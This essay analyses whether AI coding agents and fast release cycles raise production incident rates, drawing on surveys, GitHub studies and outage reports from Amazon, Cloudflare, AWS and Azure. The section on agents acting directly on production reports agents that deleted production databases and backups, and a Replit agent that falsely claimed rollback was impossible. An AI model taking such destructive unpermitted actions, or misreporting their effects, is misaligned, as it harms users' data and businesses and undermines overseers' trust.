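Some of the most frequent releases now come from the makers of coding agents. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the releases of five open-source harnesses and two older developer tools between March 2025 and February 2026. A harness is the software that connects a language model to a developer's files and tools and controls what information the model receives.

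| Tool | Releases a week |
|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 |
| Codex | 12.4 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 |
| VS Code (code editor) | 0.8 |
| GitHub CLI (command-line tool) | 0.6 |

The harnesses' releases were also small, with about 7 to 14 code submissions in each, compared with 421 for VS Code.

To test whether all these releases improved a harness, the researchers ran 35 successive versions of Qwen Code with the same language model on the same 50 tasks, each of which asks for a fix to a real bug in an open-source project. They ran every task twice with each version, for 3,500 runs in all. The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39% with no significant trend, and the peak came in one of the earliest versions. The two runs agreed in 88% of cases, so chance probably explains only part of this variation. The cost per task also rose, from about 391,000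 tokens (the pieces of text by which AI companies charge) in the first nine versions to about 668,000 in the latest.

Frequent releases can still let a fault through. Version 0.1.5 came out a day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same 26% of tasks but used 52% more tokens. Every change in it had passed the project's automated checks, because no check measured tokens. The short interval kept the release to six pull requests, which made the cause easier to find, and the researchers traced the increase to two of them. But the small release helped only once someone had measured token use. Until then, releasing ten times a week brought the increase to users sooner.

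Frequent releases weren't always small. One Qwen Code release included a single pull request that added 14,550 lines. Token use more than doubled in that release, though the share of tasks solved rose from 26% to 33%.

How the projects handled bug reports and other issues also resembles the Firefox case. OpenCode, the fastest to release, resolved issues in a median of less than a day but closed only 54% of them, while VS Code closed 89%.

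This study counts against the idea that a team improves its product simply by going through the production feedback loop more often. It doesn't show that frequent releases lowered quality, because it had no slower-releasing version of Qwen Code to compare. It also covers only one harness with one model, and it measures how well the tool works rather than how often a release breaks something.

### Larger changes and repeated mistakes

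The calculation with 100 changes assumed that every change carries the same small risk and that defects are independent. Agents may weaken both assumptions.

Deploying one change at a time doesn't make each change small. DX found that the average pull request grew from 42 lines to 72. If defects increase in proportion to length, that growth would raise a 2% chance of a defect to about 3.4%, and 100 single-change deployments would produce 3.4 failures instead of two. Still, 72 lines is not unusual by older standards. Facebook's updates averaged 92 lines in the years that Savor and colleagues studied, although half were 33 lines or shorter. Very large changes are more worrying, and an average can hide them.

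Huang and colleagues, whom Alenezi cites, found that AI-written pull requests contained more redundant code and reused less existing code. If an agent writes the same logic in several places, one misunderstanding can cause several defects.

Suppose a team asks an agent to make 20 services retry a request when another service doesn't answer, and the agent uses the same code in all of them. The code has a 2% chance of being wrong. With 20 independent changes, each carrying that risk, the team could expect 0.4 defects, and the chance of five or more would be below one in 20,000. With shared code, the expected number is still 0.4, but there is a 98% chance of no defects and a 2% chance of 20. Over many such projects, the change failure rate would be the same in both cases, but the team using shared code would have fewer and much worse incidents.

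Deploying the services one at a time can still help if the first failure appears before the rest are live. If the faulty retry breaks the first service within minutes, the team can stop and fix the code once, before it reaches the other 19. But if the retry causes trouble only under heavy traffic, and the team deploys all 20 services between Monday and Wednesday, they will all have the fault when it first shows on a busy Friday.

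## What makes an incident severe

A wrong delivery estimate and a deleted customer database each count as one failed deployment, but engineers who expect agents to cause severe incidents are worried about failures like the deleted database. The two failures differ in four ways.

### Four properties of severity

| Property | Meaning | A mild case | A severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast radius | Share of users, data or systems affected | Checkout fails for the 1% of customers in a canary release | Checkout fails for everyone |
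| Duration | Time until users can work normally again | Five minutes | A day |
| Irreversibility | Harm that remains after service returns | Customers saw a wrong picture | The order records are gone and there is no backup |
| Spread | Failures that the first one sets off in other systems | Only one shop's checkout fails | A login service fails, and hundreds of shops that depend on it lock out their customers |

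The total disruption from an outage is its blast radius multiplied by its duration. An outage that stops 100,000 customers for one hour and one that stops 5,000 customers for 20 hours both amount to 100,000 customer-hours. This calculation doesn't capture irreversible harm, because a company that loses its records may never get back to normal, even if its website returns quickly. It is also hard to estimate in advance how far an incident will spread, because the engineers who make the faulty change may not control the systems that fail next, or even know about them.

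Companies often define severity by how many customers an incident affects. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says on the page listing its public incident reports that it will publish one when an issue has a "broad and significant customer impact". One small customer permanently losing its database would not meet that threshold, even though the loss could put the customer out of business.

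### Three causes and two kinds of delay

People use the phrase "AI outage" for failures with quite different causes:

- **Defective code.** An agent writes faulty code, which passes the tests and review and reaches production through the normal pipeline.
- **Direct action.** An agent that has access to production changes or deletes something there, without sending any code through the pipeline.
- **Configuration or automation.** A change to a system's settings, or a program that manages the system automatically, causes a failure in which no coding agent took part.

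"Slower release" can also mean two things. A team can wait longer before deploying a change, which helps only if someone uses the time to check it. Or the team can deploy on the same day but roll the change out to users more gradually, which helps only if the fault shows before the change reaches everyone.

### Amazon's retail outages

The best-known suspected case of defective code is a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in one week. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times, and Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders. On 5 March, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that this second outage lost 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times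 as many as on 2 March.

Amazon and the press disagree about AI's role. Roytburg summarises Financial Times reporting that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the phrase before the meeting to discuss it. *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, an extract from a Business Insider report, cites an internal review that listed Amazon's AI tool Q among the primary contributors to the 2 March incident.

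Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its own systems had let the engineer's error have a "broader impact than it should have".

If Q gave the bad advice, a reviewer could reasonably list it as a contributor even though a person made the change. This is a guess, because Amazon's statement doesn't identify the incident or the tool. The deleted phrase is harder to reconcile with Amazon's denial, because it referred to incidents over several months and the denial covers outages from about one week. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that agent-written code caused the March outages, and it leaves open what caused the earlier incidents.

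The review rules are also in dispute. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Internal documents did describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, including ordering and payments. Engineers had to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. Particle's *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* also lists two-person reviews and audits by executives. These rules covered changes to critical systems whether or not AI helped write them, so they are consistent with Amazon's statement.

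Amazon therefore slowed down. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, called this "controlled friction". It is unclear whether the same friction would have prevented the outages. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon blamed an early-March outage on a software deployment, so when and how the software was released could have mattered. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, another extract from Business Insider, describes updates that spread widely because the systems distributing them lacked suitable safeguards. A more gradual rollout would probably have limited how far those updates spread. In other cases, engineers had bypassed the requirement for two people to authorise a change, or there was no such requirement. A second reviewer might have stopped some of those changes, but the public accounts don't describe them in enough detail to tell whether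 a reviewer would have noticed the faults.

### Agents that act directly on production

In July 2025, an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, within the first 12 days of his coding experiment with it. The agent reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin soon found that the rollback did work, according to a post of his that LatestLY reproduces. The loss was reversible, but a user who believed the agent might have given up on the data.

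Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility and wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and building a planning-only mode for the agent. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reports.

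A similar deletion in April 2026 did more damage. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and its founder, Jer Crane, says some of them cannot operate without it. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sent a single request to the hosting company Railway that deleted the production database and the backups stored on the same volume (a unit of storage similar to a disk).

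The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that PocketOS had not realised could delete volumes. The Verge warns that some of these details come from the agent's own explanation, which may be unreliable. Crane blames the agent, Railway's interface and an industry that he thinks markets safety faster than it delivers it.

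ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Railway, the hosting company, helped restore PocketOS's data, and that it took 30 hours to restore the business. The deletion was reversible, but only with Railway's help, and rental companies had to cope in the meantime.

The third case is much milder, although it happened at a much larger company. The Financial Times reported that AWS suffered a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to The Standard's summary of the report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Amazon calls the interruption brief, without giving a duration, and says it affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon received no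 customer inquiries about it. The Financial Times also reported a second AI-related incident, but Amazon says the claim that it affected AWS is entirely false.

Amazon attributes the December interruption to user error, because someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions that determines what a user or program may do. It told reporters that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, according to The Decoder. The misconfigured role explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment but not why it chose to, and a person with the same permissions might have tried a less drastic fix. Both the permissions and the agent's choice contributed.

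Releasing less often would not have prevented any of these deletions, because none of them began with a release. Requiring a colleague's approval might have stopped Kiro, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. For Lemkin's and Crane's databases, narrower permissions and separately stored backups would have mattered far more than release timing.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

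Much larger outages have come from configuration and automation. Cloudflare, AWS and Microsoft each published a detailed account of a large outage in late 2025, and none of them blamed a coding agent.

Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for many other websites. Cloudflare (2025) describes how a change to database permissions stopped most of that traffic:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions so that they could control each user's access more precisely. They applied the change to the database gradually.
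2. An automated query built a file from this database every five minutes. The file listed features, the traits that Cloudflare's software uses to recognise bots. On the updated parts of the database, the query now returned duplicate entries.
3. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software accepted at most 200. The duplicates pushed the file over the limit.
4. Cloudflare sent the file to every machine in its network. The software that routes traffic crashed when it read the file, and visitors saw error pages.

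The first errors reached customers at 11:28. For a while the network kept failing and recovering, because the query produced a good file whenever it ran on a part of the database that engineers had not yet updated. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, also failed, by coincidence, so engineers suspected an attack and lost time. Most traffic flowed again at 14:30, after they restored an older file, and the network fully recovered at 17:06. It was Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019, and it affected X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes, which monitors internet outages.

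The permissions change was already going out gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose and did little to contain it. The fault spread through the file, which went everywhere at once. Cloudflare has good reason to send the file out quickly, since attackers change their tactics quickly and old information about bots is less useful. But the software crashed as soon as it read the file, so trying each new file on a few machines for a minute would probably have prevented the outage with little delay.

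### AWS, 19–20 October 2025

The AWS outage began in the Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. The fault was in the automation that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's system for turning names into server addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan for which servers should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that if one fails, the others can continue.

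1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, began applying it and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of these and began deleting plans that were now far out of date.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had made its check too early to notice the problem.
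4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every server address for DynamoDB in the region and left the automation unable to repair the entry.

The fault was a race condition, which appears only when several processes act in a particular order. Programs could no longer find DynamoDB, and engineers had to restore its addresses by hand, which took a little over two and a half hours.

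The outage lasted about 14.5 hours because the failure had spread. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, relies on DynamoDB to keep track of the physical machines underneath. While DynamoDB was down, EC2 lost its up-to-date records of many machines. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 tried to check so many machines at once that the checks timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. Once they had cleared the queue, a backlog of network settings delayed the connection of new servers, and the system that distributes traffic began removing healthy servers because its checks wrongly marked them as unhealthy. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, but some callers to call centres using Amazon Connect heard busy tones or silence.

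A slower release might not have revealed the AWS defect, because it took an unlikely sequence of delays to trigger it. AWS says the defect was latent, meaning it was already in the system, and names no new release as the trigger. It doesn't say when engineers introduced the faulty code. The simulations that Datadog's engineers used to find timing faults seem better suited to a defect like this than a longer wait before release.

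### Azure Front Door, 9 and 29 October 2025

Azure Front Door, Microsoft's worldwide network for routing users' requests to the right application, already had many of the protections that advocates of careful releases recommend. When a customer changed a setting, the change went to a few locations first and then to progressively larger groups (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*). At each stage, the system checked for errors and delays before continuing. The full process took five to ten minutes.

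On 29 October, a sequence of configuration changes across two versions of Microsoft's software produced settings that crashed the servers. The settings passed the health check at every stage because the servers crashed only later, while clearing old settings from memory. By then the bad settings had spread worldwide and entered the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for rollbacks. To recover, the servers had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about four and a half hours.

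The disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites, according to InfoQ (2025). Microsoft's status messages, which Centrilogic's *Azure Front Door* (2025) reproduces, also list databases, healthcare services and Entra ID, which many organisations use for signing in.

This is the strongest case for a slower rollout. If each stage had lasted longer than the delay before the crash, the fault would have appeared in a few locations and the rollout would have stopped there. Microsoft responded by adding stages and longer waits, so that a change took about 45 minutes to spread. But Tiwari and colleagues don't say how long the servers ran before crashing, so it is unclear whether 45 minutes would have been enough.

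Microsoft also made the servers finish processing new settings immediately, so a fault shows within ten seconds at each stage. This change may matter more than the longer waits. Microsoft planned to return to nearly the old speed once it had added more safeguards. Customers have reason to want faster updates, because the settings include firewall rules they may need to change during an attack.

Slow releases had already failed to catch part of the problem. Microsoft takes two to three weeks to roll out a new version of Azure Front Door's own software, but the memory fault that caused the crash still reached its servers. Only an unusual combination of settings exposed the fault.

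An earlier outage on 9 October had a different cause. The protection system had blocked a set of faulty settings, as intended, but engineers then bypassed it while cleaning up by hand. The service's availability fell by about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa. The settings were already two days old, so a longer wait would not have helped unless engineers had also left the protection in place.

### The November 2026 outages

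A year later, a run of outages within one week led many people to suspect a common cause, and some blamed AI. For the Associated Press, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations:

| Date | Organisation | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and other services failed worldwide | A latent defect in a network fix, and a failure during a server upgrade |
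| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | US flights stayed on the ground for more than four hours | A malfunction in the agency's network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments were late | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Flights left late | A system outage, with no further detail |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare had interruptions | An internal update |
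| 17 November | Marriott | Customers had trouble signing in | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | An internal network for classified information went offline | Security patches, after which some systems failed to restart |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the disruptions were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also said that neither AI nor agents caused its outage. The Associated Press reported a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system, but that was separate from these outages. The other companies have published too little to rule out that agent-written code contributed, but nothing in the reporting suggests that it did.

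In most of these cases, the public explanations also give too little detail to tell whether a slower release would have helped. Apple's update might have done less harm if it had gone out more gradually, but Apple didn't describe the fault or the rollout. Microsoft had begun deploying its network fix over the summer, and months in production had not exposed the defect.

AI may have contributed indirectly to the outage at the National Security Agency. It had recently helped to find serious security holes in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were rushing to install the patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this patching had caused the outage. Testing the patches for longer might have prevented it, but would have left known holes open to attackers.

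## Whether agent-written changes cause more incidents

None of the main studies directly tests whether agents cause more incidents. A direct test would compare how often agents' changes break production with how often engineers' changes of the same size and risk do. Each study instead counts something related, and some of these counts are much closer to incidents than others.

| What a study counts | Example | Why it can mislead |
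|---|---|---|
| Opinions | A manager says that AI code caused an outage | Managers can misjudge the cause, and they rarely have a comparison |
| Code quality | An automated checker flags more problems in the code | Many flagged problems never affect a user |
| Pipeline failures | A test fails after a merge | The test may have stopped the fault before production |
| Reverts | A team removes a change it had merged | Teams also remove changes that work but that they no longer want |
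| Incidents | Customers can't check out | The count also rises when a company makes more changes or keeps better records |

### DORA's surveys

*AI Impact Brief*, a vendor's summary of DORA's 2024 survey, reports DORA's estimate that when AI adoption rose by 25%, delivery stability fell by 7.2% and throughput by 1.5%. It quotes Laura Tacho, who blamed larger batches of changes rather than bad code.

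In DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. DORA based this on respondents' answers about how they used AI and how their teams delivered software. Because 95% of them already relied on AI, the comparison is mostly between heavier and lighter users.

The two years' numbers can't be compared directly because, as Harvey told TechTarget, DORA measured outcomes differently in 2025 and expressed the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely respondents' answers vary. DORA's chart of these effects goes no higher than 0.2. An effect of that size would move a team from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, so AI's link with instability is modest. It was still the second-largest of the ten effects DORA estimated, behind the rise in how effective individuals felt.

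DORA's survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't establish the report's claim that AI "increases" instability. Bhati (2026) makes the same objection in *Beyond Code Generation*, a review of research on coding agents. Pressure to ship might lead teams both to use more AI and to cause more failures. The survey also didn't record how severe each failure was, and most respondents had not yet used agents, so its result is mainly about AI assistance in general.

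Respondents who used more AI also reported better code quality, which seems to contradict the instability. DORA's explanation is that each piece of code may be fine, but teams produce more code than their tests and reviewers can handle. Alternatively, developers may overrate code they didn't have to write.

### DORA's 2026 report and the 242% figure

In late July 2026, DORA's list of publications had no annual survey report for that year. The newest item was *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide to estimating the return on money spent on AI. Google Cloud, which publishes the guide, sells AI tools and consulting.

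The guide includes a sample calculation for a company with 500 technical staff. Before AI, the company deploys 50 times a year with a change failure rate of 5%. With AI, it deploys 56 times and fails 6% of the time. Each failure takes four hours to repair, at $100,000 an hour:

- Before: 50 × 0.05 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000
- After: 56 × 0.06 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000

DORA calls the extra $344,000 the "instability tax". It assumed the rise in the failure rate from 5% to 6% for the example, and nobody measured it. The calculation is still useful for showing that two small increases, 12% more deployments and a failure rate one percentage point higher, together produce a third more failed deployments. But it treats every failure as an average one, so a figure of $400,000 would not reflect the loss to a company that permanently lost its order records.

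Faros, the analytics firm that also counted unreviewed merges, reports that incidents per pull request are up 242% and monthly incidents nearly 60%. The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* presents these figures as DORA findings, but neither is in DORA's guide. The two sources are easy to confuse because Faros's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* lists the firm's own 2026 figures in an article about DORA's survey. Citing the blog post for DORA's view and Faros as confirmation counts the same dataset twice.

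### Faros's incident counts

Faros has the largest dataset here that includes actual incidents. It took two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams and compared each organisation's period of lowest AI use with its period of highest use. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) and Faros's summary of it report these changes:

| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
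|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Size of pull requests | +51.3% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Deployments per week | −11.7% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

The rise in incidents per pull request is hard to square with the rest of the table. Suppose a company keeps the same number of developers. Its monthly incidents grow by 57.9% and its pull requests by 16.2%, so the number of incidents per pull request should grow by

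1.579 ÷ 1.162 − 1 ≈ 36%

The 242.7% figure could be right only if the number of pull requests had fallen by more than half. The same check for bugs gives a rise of 33% (1.54 ÷ 1.162), close to the 28.7% that Faros reports.

This may be because Faros averaged the ratio over many organisations. An organisation that went from one incident to six would contribute a rise of 500%, and a few like that could dominate the average. The increase in monthly incidents is therefore safer to quote, though it is still large.

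Faros also says in a heading that the probability of an incident per merged change has more than tripled, but explains below it that the figure is a ratio, not a probability, because one pull request can be linked to several incidents and some incidents have nothing to do with the latest merge. Faros doesn't separate agent-written pull requests from human-written ones. It sells software that tracks what companies spend on AI and what they get for it, so it benefits when managers worry about both.

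The teams in the table also seem to have been moving away from small releases. With 16.2% more pull requests, each 51.3% larger, and 11.7% fewer deployments, the average deployment would contain about twice as much changed code as before. Harvey and Majors recommend small releases instead. Faros's data are good evidence that companies had more incidents as their use of AI grew, but provide little evidence about teams that use agents and keep their deployments small.

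DORA argues that good tests, platforms and working habits protect a team from AI's downsides, but Faros found the same deterioration in organisations with mature practices. They may both be right, because a team with good practices can see a steep percentage rise in failures and still cause customers far fewer outages than a weaker team. In Alenezi's simulation, using AI for both coding and the pipeline raised the stronger team's failed deployments by 171% and the weaker team's by 109%, yet the stronger team still had fewer than half as many failures each week.

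### Failing pipelines and worried managers

*Don't Panic* (Meiss, 2026), a set of conference slides, summarizes CircleCI's data on 28 million pipeline runs. In September 2025, 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded, the lowest share in more than five years, compared with the mid-80s in 2023 and 2024. By March 2026 the share had risen to 76.7%. The median time to get a failed main branch working again was 72 minutes, 13% longer than a year earlier.

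These failures happened in the pipeline, and most probably never reached a customer. A team that adds stricter tests will see more failed runs but may have fewer incidents. The longer repair time is more worrying, since a team with a broken main branch may have to wait to release an urgent fix. CircleCI sells pipelines, so it benefits if companies look to pipelines to solve their problems with AI.

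In July and August 2026, the debugging company Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies about AI coding tools. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to these tools in the previous six months.

That share would be unsurprising even if AI wrote code exactly as safely as engineers do. Suppose AI helps write half of a company's changes and the company has three incidents in six months, each equally likely to come from either half. The chance that at least one involves AI-assisted code is

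1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Large companies often have more than three incidents in six months. To learn anything about relative risk, Undo would also have needed to ask how many incidents came from code people wrote without AI.

Other answers in the survey are more informative. The managers estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their engineers fully understood it, and 93% said that an AI hallucination, a confident but false answer, had led someone to misdiagnose a problem. If they are right, AI may be making some incidents longer, whether or not it changes how many there are. Undo sells tools for understanding and debugging code, so it has a commercial interest in both findings. It also surveyed only companies with complex, mission-critical software, which are likely to have the most trouble.

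### Comparing open-source projects

The studies with the best comparisons use public code, where researchers can see which pull requests came from agents but can't see incidents.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, estimated what happens to a project after it begins using agents. They looked at projects on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers share code, and proceeded in four steps:

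1. They dated each project's adoption to the month of its first pull request from an agent, and kept only projects with at least ten such pull requests.
2. They matched each one with up to three similar projects that had not adopted agents, using the programming language, the project's age and its activity in earlier months.
3. They measured both groups every month.
4. They attributed to agents the difference between the change in the adopting projects and the change in the matched ones.

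For example, if an adopting project goes from 100 warnings to 130 while its match goes from 100 to 110, the estimated effect is 20 additional warnings. Subtracting the match's increase removes trends that affect both projects, such as those caused by a new version of a programming language.

They analysed 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools separately from 117 that already used an AI code editor.

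| Outcome | No earlier AI tools | Already used an AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | +3% (could be chance) |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% (could be chance) |
| Warnings from an automated checker | +18% | +19% (could be chance) |
| Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow | +35% | +43% |

The projects that already used AI gained almost no speed from agents, but their code became much harder to follow. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for the amount of code in each project, so growth alone doesn't explain this. Complex code could plausibly lead to more incidents later, because engineers find it harder to predict what a change will do and to find the fault when something breaks. The study didn't test that link.

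The matching also seems to have been imperfect. The statistical model used to choose the matches distinguished adopters from other projects with an accuracy score of 0.92 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This suggests that few available projects closely resembled the adopters. In projects that had already used an AI editor, complexity was higher even two months before the first agent pull request. The researchers call these early differences concerning, though not widespread enough to show a steady trend. Some of the increase may therefore come from whatever led a project to adopt agents, such as a push to add features quickly.

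A comparison of individual changes gives more mixed results. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from five agents and a matched group of people, all from December 2024 to July 2025. Projects later reverted 6.1% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those from people and 14.5% of those from Devin, another coding agent.

This comes closest to comparing agent and human changes, and it counts against the simple claim that agents write worse changes than people. But a revert can be routine cleanup as well as an emergency fix, and many public projects have no production service that could fail. Developers also choose which tasks to give each agent. If they mostly gave Codex small, well-defined tasks, that would partly explain its low revert rate. The two studies draw on the same collection of agent pull requests, AIDev, so they are not fully independent.

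### More commits than releases

The risk to users depends on how much of the new code reaches them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, combining public activity with Microsoft's internal data on which AI tools they used. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to AI.

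The table shows the estimates for developers who used all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. A release in this study is a numbered version that a project packages and publishes, so a website that deploys continuously might never have one. Still, the smaller rise in releases is consistent with Undo's survey, in which 79% of the managers said their release cycles were no faster than before AI.

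Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still do at later stages, such as reviewing pull requests. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula for this relationship, if the two have equal weight at some stage,

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

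The amount of code and human effort both start at 1, which gives an output of 1. If the amount of code then grows without limit and human effort stays the same, that stage's output approaches (½)^(−1/3), or about 1.26, an increase of only 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show why a large increase in commits can lead to only a small increase in releases.

Most of the extra code hasn't led to extra releases, which is partly reassuring about incidents because the number of occasions for failure has grown much more slowly than the number of commits. New apps also increased in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but no increase was found in total use, and a failure in an app with hardly any users affects few people.

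But each release probably contains more commits, about 2.2 times as many (2.8 divided by 1.3). This figure is rough because the estimates are averages over different developers, but it is similar to the doubling of code per deployment that Faros's numbers imply. The study has no data on incidents and leaves out companies' internal software. The people who slow down releases often also catch faults, so a team that speeds up releases by skipping review would release more of its agents' work with less protection.

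### Other explanations for the increase

The rise in monthly incidents that Faros reports is large enough to take seriously, but several other things changed along with the use of agents. Whether to adjust for them depends on the question. A customer whose payments fail is affected the same way whether the cause was worse code or more code, but an engineer deciding whether to let an agent make a particular change needs to know which it was.

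The number of changes matters most for total incidents, because more changes lead to more failures even if the change failure rate stays constant. InfoQ reports that Spotify reviewed its reliability controls because its number of merged changes had doubled.

The size of changes can make agents look worse than they are. Suppose small changes cause an incident 1% of the time and large ones 5%, whoever writes them:

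| Author | Small changes | Large changes | Expected incidents | Incidents per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 800 | 200 | 18 | 1.8% |
| Agents | 400 | 600 | 34 | 3.4% |

The agents seem almost twice as dangerous as the engineers, although an agent's change is just as safe as an engineer's change of the same size. Agents can also look safer than they are, for example if a team lets them fix spelling mistakes while engineers rewrite the payment system.

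The effect of review is harder to separate from the effect of who wrote the code, because agents affect how much review people do. Meiss reports on a 2026 survey of 1,149 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking software. In it, 96% didn't fully trust AI code, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. When an unreviewed change from an agent fails, one can blame the agent for the mistake or the team for not reviewing it. Code written by engineers would probably also cause more incidents if nobody reviewed it.

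The age of a project also matters. DORA cites Stanford research in which AI made developers 35–40% more productive on simple new projects, but often 10% or less on complex old ones. Teams therefore have a reason to use agents most on new software. New software tends to have more faults, so comparing agent-written changes with human-written ones could overstate how often agents cause incidents. But fewer people depend on new software, so the comparison could also understate how much damage agents could do in an older system.

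Companies may also have become better at recording incidents. If a company adopts agents in the same year that it buys a monitoring tool that opens an incident whenever the checkout slows down for a minute, the number of recorded incidents rises although customers notice no difference. The Faros comparison is vulnerable to this because the period of highest AI use usually comes later than the period of lowest use. Records of what caused an incident are also unreliable. Engineers may blame AI more readily once managers are asking about it, or leave it out to avoid discussing it, and the dispute over Amazon's outages shows how much can depend on what counts as AI involvement.

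Finally, agents have improved quickly, so the evidence is already old. Kraishan's pull requests date from before August 2025, and most of the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025. The agents available in December 2026 can complete much longer tasks and probably make fewer mistakes on the same tasks. But teams respond to better agents by giving them more work. If each change is half as likely to contain a defect but the agent makes three times as many changes, the team still has 50% more defects. Teams may also trust a better agent with riskier changes, such as changes to stored data, where a single defect can do far more harm.

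### The measurement that is missing

The figure that would settle much of this is the number of incidents per production change of equal size and risk, broken down by who wrote the change and how severe the incident was. A company could produce it from records that it mostly has already. For each change, it would note:

- whether an engineer, an engineer with AI, or an agent working alone wrote it
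- how many lines it has and what it touches, such as the text of a help page or the payment ledger
- who or what reviewed it
- when it reached production
- which incidents it caused, and the blast radius, duration and irreversible harm of each

The company would then compare, say, agents' 50-line changes to the checkout with engineers' changes of the same size there. Grading incidents by severity is feasible, since Facebook was doing it for thousands of failures more than a decade ago. Linking each incident to the change that caused it takes more work, and sometimes no single change is the cause.

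The incident rate also depends on which changes are counted. Bhati proposes counting only "production-qualified changes", which have passed the review, tests, security checks and operational checks that their risk requires. This avoids giving agents credit for code that nobody uses. In a Stanford dataset of 6,000 coding sessions that Bhati cites, only 44% of the code agents produced survived into users' commits. Counting incidents per line generated would therefore make agents look safer than counting incidents per line kept.

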